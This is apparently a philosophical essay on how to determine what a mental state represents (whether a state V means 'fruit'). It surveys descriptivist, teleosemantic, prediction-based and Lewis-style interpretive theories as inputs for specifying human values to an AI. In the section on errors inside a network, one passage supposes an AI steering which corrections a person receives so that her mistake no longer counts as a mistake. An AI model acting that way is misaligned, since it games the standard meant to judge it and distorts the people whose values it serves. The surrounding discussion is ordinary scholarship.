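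A hidden cause can also make the description of what she expects much shorter. Suppose she relies on ten signs of fruit, each either present or absent. It takes 1,023 numbers to give the probability of every combination. If the signs are independent of each other once we know whether there is fruit, 21 numbers are enough, one for how common fruit is and two for each sign.

Ku calls this approach neo-descriptivist. Each term has an *intension*, a rule that gives its referent in any possible world. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to the same animals, but they have different intensions. Because the intension depends only on the brain, it can help explain behaviour without appeal to distant objects.

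If V means *the common cause of that look, smell and taste*, this excludes wax fruit, which tastes wrong, and the light reaching her eyes, which doesn't affect taste. It also excludes a pulse that fires V directly, because the pulse produces none of the sensations. The tree is a common cause too, but further back. Electrodes in her sensory nerves could produce all the sensations and would then fit the description, though Ku could reply that the description concerns her past sensations, which fruit caused. Either way, we need the causal model to find out what causes her sensations, so Ku's semantics also needs the facts that covariation relies on. The difference is that in Ku's semantics, the brain's own reasoning determines which causes matter.

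The thermostat whose switch may control either a heater or an air conditioner comes from a 2021 comment on a talk by Ku. The commenter used it to question whether anything inside the brain could determine what a person wants. We could not tell whether two such thermostats had conflicting goals without tracing their wires. The commenter added that a superintelligence might conclude that people value pleasant brain states if the first human it met had electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. If it first met humans living as our ancestors did, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies, although the brains would be basically the same.

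Ku replied that the simplest systems with goals refer only to their own sensory states. The thermostat's goal would then concern its spring, not the room. But whether the thermostat tends to bend the spring or straighten it still depends on the wiring, so the objection stands for thermostats. The objection is weaker for people, who usually have beliefs about what their switches do. If a woman thinks a switch controls the heater, she is trying to warm the room when she presses it, even if an electrician has connected it to the air conditioner.

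The commenter was willing to assign the labels according to the better explanation, but wanted to know for whom it should be better. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle, could use physics alone to predict which button a person will press, without mentioning beliefs or desires. The commenter would want the demon to model people by their own standards of what counts as a belief or desire.

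Ku's code partly addresses this because its standards, such as short descriptions and coherent beliefs, are explicit, so the demon could apply them whether or not it found them useful. But the length of a description depends on the language we write it in. The choice of language matters little when we compare a good theory of the whole brain with a bad one, but it could easily decide between two labels for V that differ by a few words.

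### What the map was drawn to fit

Mutual information is symmetric, so a map and a town carry the same amount of information about each other, but only the map is about anything. In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski (2023) explains this difference by the fact that the map-maker changes the map to fit the town, not the reverse. On this account, a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. This is a form of teleosemantics, like Millikan's theory, but it puts less emphasis on biology, so the optimising process can be learning as well as evolution.

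On a rival view, we would slide a transparent map over the ground until it fits as well as possible, and treat any features that still don't match as false beliefs. Demski objects that a blindfolded person who is in Paris but believes she is in London might have a detailed picture of her surroundings that is entirely wrong. Perhaps years of more accurate beliefs would settle what the picture is about, but Demski doubts that they always would. Another objection is that the meaning of one corner of the map would depend on all the others. If someone wrote a love letter on the map, the letter would affect the best fit. For Demski, each symbol's meaning depends only on what that symbol was optimised to reflect.

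Since the woman learned only from real fruit, Demski's theory can treat wax fruit and electrode pulses as sources of error. It still uses covariation, because Demski uses "fit" to mean high mutual information that someone could decode using an intended correspondence. It also has the frog problem, because whenever V's fit with *fruit* improved, its fit with *thing that looks like fruit* improved equally, and Demski's definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

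A later post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is *historically* optimised if a past process optimised it. It is *structurally* optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming it serves a purpose. When drifting gas molecules happen to spell "1+1=2", the pattern means something in the structural sense but not the historical one. The same is true of Swampman's first thoughts, although Demski, like Dretske, would expect him to acquire meaningful ones quickly. Demski sees a reasonable case for either sense.

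The structural sense would make V easier to label, since we would not need a record of the woman's childhood. But we would expect nearly the same wiring whether V serves to reflect fruit or things that look like fruit. A commenter on the post suggested requiring one mechanism that produces the state and another that uses it. This would give Swampman thoughts without giving meaning to the gas, though the commenter conceded that several possible using mechanisms might fit one state equally well.

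### Errors inside a network

Researchers who try to work out what the parts of a neural network represent face the same problem. Wentworth discusses it with the philosopher Steve Petersen in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025). Suppose a network that removes noise from pictures has a pattern of activity that represents horses. The network activates this pattern when given a blurred picture of a cow at night, and fills in a horse. A researcher looking for a pattern that is active when and only when there is a horse will not find one. A researcher who does find the horse pattern may conclude that it represents a mixture of things, when in fact the network has made a mistake.

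Wentworth and Petersen consider labeling a pattern by what training selected it for, as in a teleosemantic theory. Wentworth is not convinced this is the right solution, but points out that it at least allows for error, which correlation alone does not.

Several commenters doubted that selection could assign the labels. Training rewards the performance of the whole network, which might recognise animals perfectly using parts that each respond to some odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines. In that case training would not have selected any part for detecting horses. A later stage might also correct an earlier stage's mistake, so that the network as a whole makes none. If some later process stops the woman from biting into wax pears, it may be wrong to say that *she* took them for fruit, even though V fired.

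Another commenter thought selection was irrelevant, because people can be right or wrong about whether something in the sky is a star or a comet even if this has never affected anyone's survival. The commenter proposed that a state is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. Someone who sees the cow and confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse is mistaken. But if she expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, her state may mean *horse or cow at night*.

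This test gives a clear answer for V. Suppose the woman lives where one piece in three is wax. If V meant *fruit or wax fruit*, she would expect juice about two times in three when V fired. If she is nearly certain of juice every time, V means *fruit* and she is often wrong. The pulse also leads to a bad prediction, since she reaches out and finds nothing. We could carry out the test without knowing anything about her past, by watching what surprises her.

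It does require us to know that she was predicting juice, and a prediction has content too. We could follow Ku and treat it as a prediction about her own sensations. Wentworth says his own view is closer to this kind, on which beliefs concern the connections between past and future observations. But then her predictions would never fail if a machine supplied every sensation of eating fruit. Nor would they fail if the missing friend she hopes is living happily had died years ago, provided she never found out.

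Another suggestion was to keep selection but use future selection to assign the labels. If you mistake a cow for a horse, and a friend will later correct you and so change your brain, then your brain was malfunctioning when it responded to the cow as a horse. This handles ordinary corrections well, but it is a risky rule for an AI that can influence which corrections occur. If the AI kept the woman from ever biting into wax fruit, V would no longer count as mistaken about it.

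### Making sense of the whole person

It may be better to interpret all of a person's states together. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other situations, and asks how these facts determine his beliefs, desires and meanings. Of the six constraints Lewis lists, the most important here are the Rationalization Principle, which requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves, and the Principle of Charity, which requires that he believe and desire what he ought to.

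Neither principle is enough on its own. When the woman bites into an apple, she may want fruit and believe that the apple is fruit, or want wax and believe that it is wax. Both pairs make sense of the bite, but charity excludes the second pair because she has no reason to believe that the apple is wax, and wax is an odd thing to want to eat.

A simple version of charity, which makes as many of her beliefs true as possible, risks reviving the disjunction problem. If V means *fruit or wax fruit*, she is right about everything in the shop window, although her beliefs that such things are sweet and grow on trees count against that reading. Siantonas (2023) proposes that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person is best disposed to know things, but her beliefs about the window might favour the disjunction on that version too. Lewis avoids the difficulty by requiring us to ascribe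 to her the errors we would have made with the same evidence. Most people would take a good wax pear behind glass for a pear, so we should say that she did.

The Rationalization Principle suggests a direct test, in which the woman is offered the AI's three possible purchases and told exactly what they are. If V's label is *fruit*, she should take the fruit. Under either of the other labels, taking it would mean giving up a much higher score. So if she takes it, *fruit* is the only one of the three labels that makes her choice rational. But she might also refuse the pulses because she is afraid of surgery, so the interpreter needs to consider many choices, including ones she never faces.

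In the *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis adds that we should interpret Karl by the scheme that works best for his kind. If a hardware state stores a certain number in one model of calculator, it still stores that number in a defective calculator of the same model, even if it no longer has its usual effects. Similarly, if surgery had disturbed the role of V in one woman's brain, V could still mean *fruit* because of its role in other people. This requires people's brains to be alike in the relevant respect, and Lewis admits that they may differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl and versions of him that might have existed.

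*Radical interpretation and decision theory* points out that it is difficult to start with charity, because working out what someone should believe given her evidence requires knowing what her evidence is, and evidence has content. Lewis and Davidson therefore seem to need to start with choices. Existing theorems show that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can deduce numerical strengths for her beliefs and desires. The paper argues that any method based on these theorems fails to settle the interpretation, does not apply to ordinary people or uses information that the interpreter cannot have.

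A person's choices could fit more than one interpretation. Suppose a woman will pay at most 30p for a ticket that wins an apple if it rains. She may think rain 50% likely and value the apple at 60p, or think it 25% likely and value the apple at £1.20. The price she would pay for an apple on a dry day won't show which is right if rain changes how much she likes apples.

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that many objections to Lewis, including some about these theorems, rest on misreadings. According to Elliott, Lewis required only that people be more rational than irrational. Lewis also thought of contents as indices that we assign to mental states much as we assign numbers to temperatures. The basic unit is a person's whole system of beliefs and desires, and common sense gives little guidance on how to divide it into parts.

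If so, Lewis's theory may not give V a label, but an AI might not need one. In the simplest version, the interpretation assigns a utility directly to each complete possible world, and the AI could use those utilities without knowing what any brain variable stands for. This is probably the best argument for charity as a way of specifying values. A drawback is that an AI with enough power could make strange cases common. Lewis expected common sense to provide few definite answers about such cases, and thought they were not worth preparing for because most would never arise.

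Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, deals with the problem of evidence by combining two theories. Williams holds that perceptual states get their content from their functions, roughly as a thermostat's metal strip does. The strip represents a room temperature because the thermostat works properly only if that temperature produces the strip's shape. The correct interpretation of a person's beliefs and desires is then the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives and does. Beliefs can be false without any malfunction, so Williams does not extend the functional theory to them. For example, someone may believe on good evidence that her garden wall will still be standing tomorrow, even though it will fall before then.

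In the woman's case, function would give the content of a visual state, such as *something red and round over there*, and rationality would determine whether she concludes that it is fruit. This division is attractive, but the distality problem remains for the visual state. The approach also requires a theory of what is reasonable, which Williams takes as given but a programmer would have to write down.

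Lewis says we must judge Karl by our own opinion of what he ought to believe and want, since using an opinion we don't hold would be no better. With an AI, it is unclear whose opinion that should be. A charitable interpreter can tell from a woman's purchases that she collects wax fruit, but if she has an unusual wish that has never affected her behaviour, the interpreter may attribute a more ordinary one to her instead.

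Interpretation also has to identify which objects a person's beliefs are about. Lewis discusses Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who has heard of London under the name "Londres" and believes that the city he has heard of under that name is pretty. Lewis holds that the belief governing Pierre's behaviour is in his head and would have been the same if he had heard of Bristol under that name instead. To protect the city Pierre cares about, an AI would have to find out which city that is by tracing the name to its source.

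### Cases that would separate them

Ku's proposal overlaps with Lewis's, because *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* makes charity one of the standards for choosing a decision algorithm. All of the proposals can exclude wax fruit and a pulse that fires V, so the ordinary fruit case does not distinguish them. They differ over two less ordinary cases: equipment gives the woman every sensation of eating fruit for the rest of her life, or an exact duplicate of her with no past sees a real apple.

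| Proposal | Does the equipment give her what V stands for? | Does the duplicate's V mean *fruit*? |
|---|---|---|
| Ku, if V concerns whatever causes such sensations | Yes | Yes |
| Ku, if V concerns what caused her past sensations | No | No |
| Historical optimisation | No | Not at first |
| Bad predictions | Yes | Yes |
| Charity | No, if she would refuse it knowing what it was | Yes |

Many people would want to answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and only charity yields both answers. This favours charity, although it depends on how the woman would choose. If she would gladly accept the equipment, even knowing there would be no fruit, then perhaps she wanted the experience all along.

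The dispute over history is harder to test. Two networks could end up with the same internal connections after different training, one on pictures of real fruit alone and the other on pictures of real and wax fruit. On the historical view, a state they share may mean *fruit* in the first network and *fruit or wax fruit* in the second. But the two would behave identically, so no experiment on the finished networks could reveal the difference, and someone who only wants to predict their behavior can ignore it.

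Experiments could help us decide whether to label parts of the brain or only the whole person. Suppose neuroscientists found a state involved both in believing that fruit was nearby and in wanting some, and that changing this state altered both. V would then have a role of its own, as Ku's approach needs. If they found no such state, and the same cells helped with many unrelated thoughts, Lewis's approach would look better.

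Davidson and Lewis also disagree about how much the constraints on interpretation could leave undecided. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* reports that Davidson compared choosing between equally good interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Lewis thought that if two quite different interpretations satisfied every constraint perfectly, we must have missed a constraint. For an AI, the comparison with temperature scales is reassuring only if both interpretations would lead to the same purchase.
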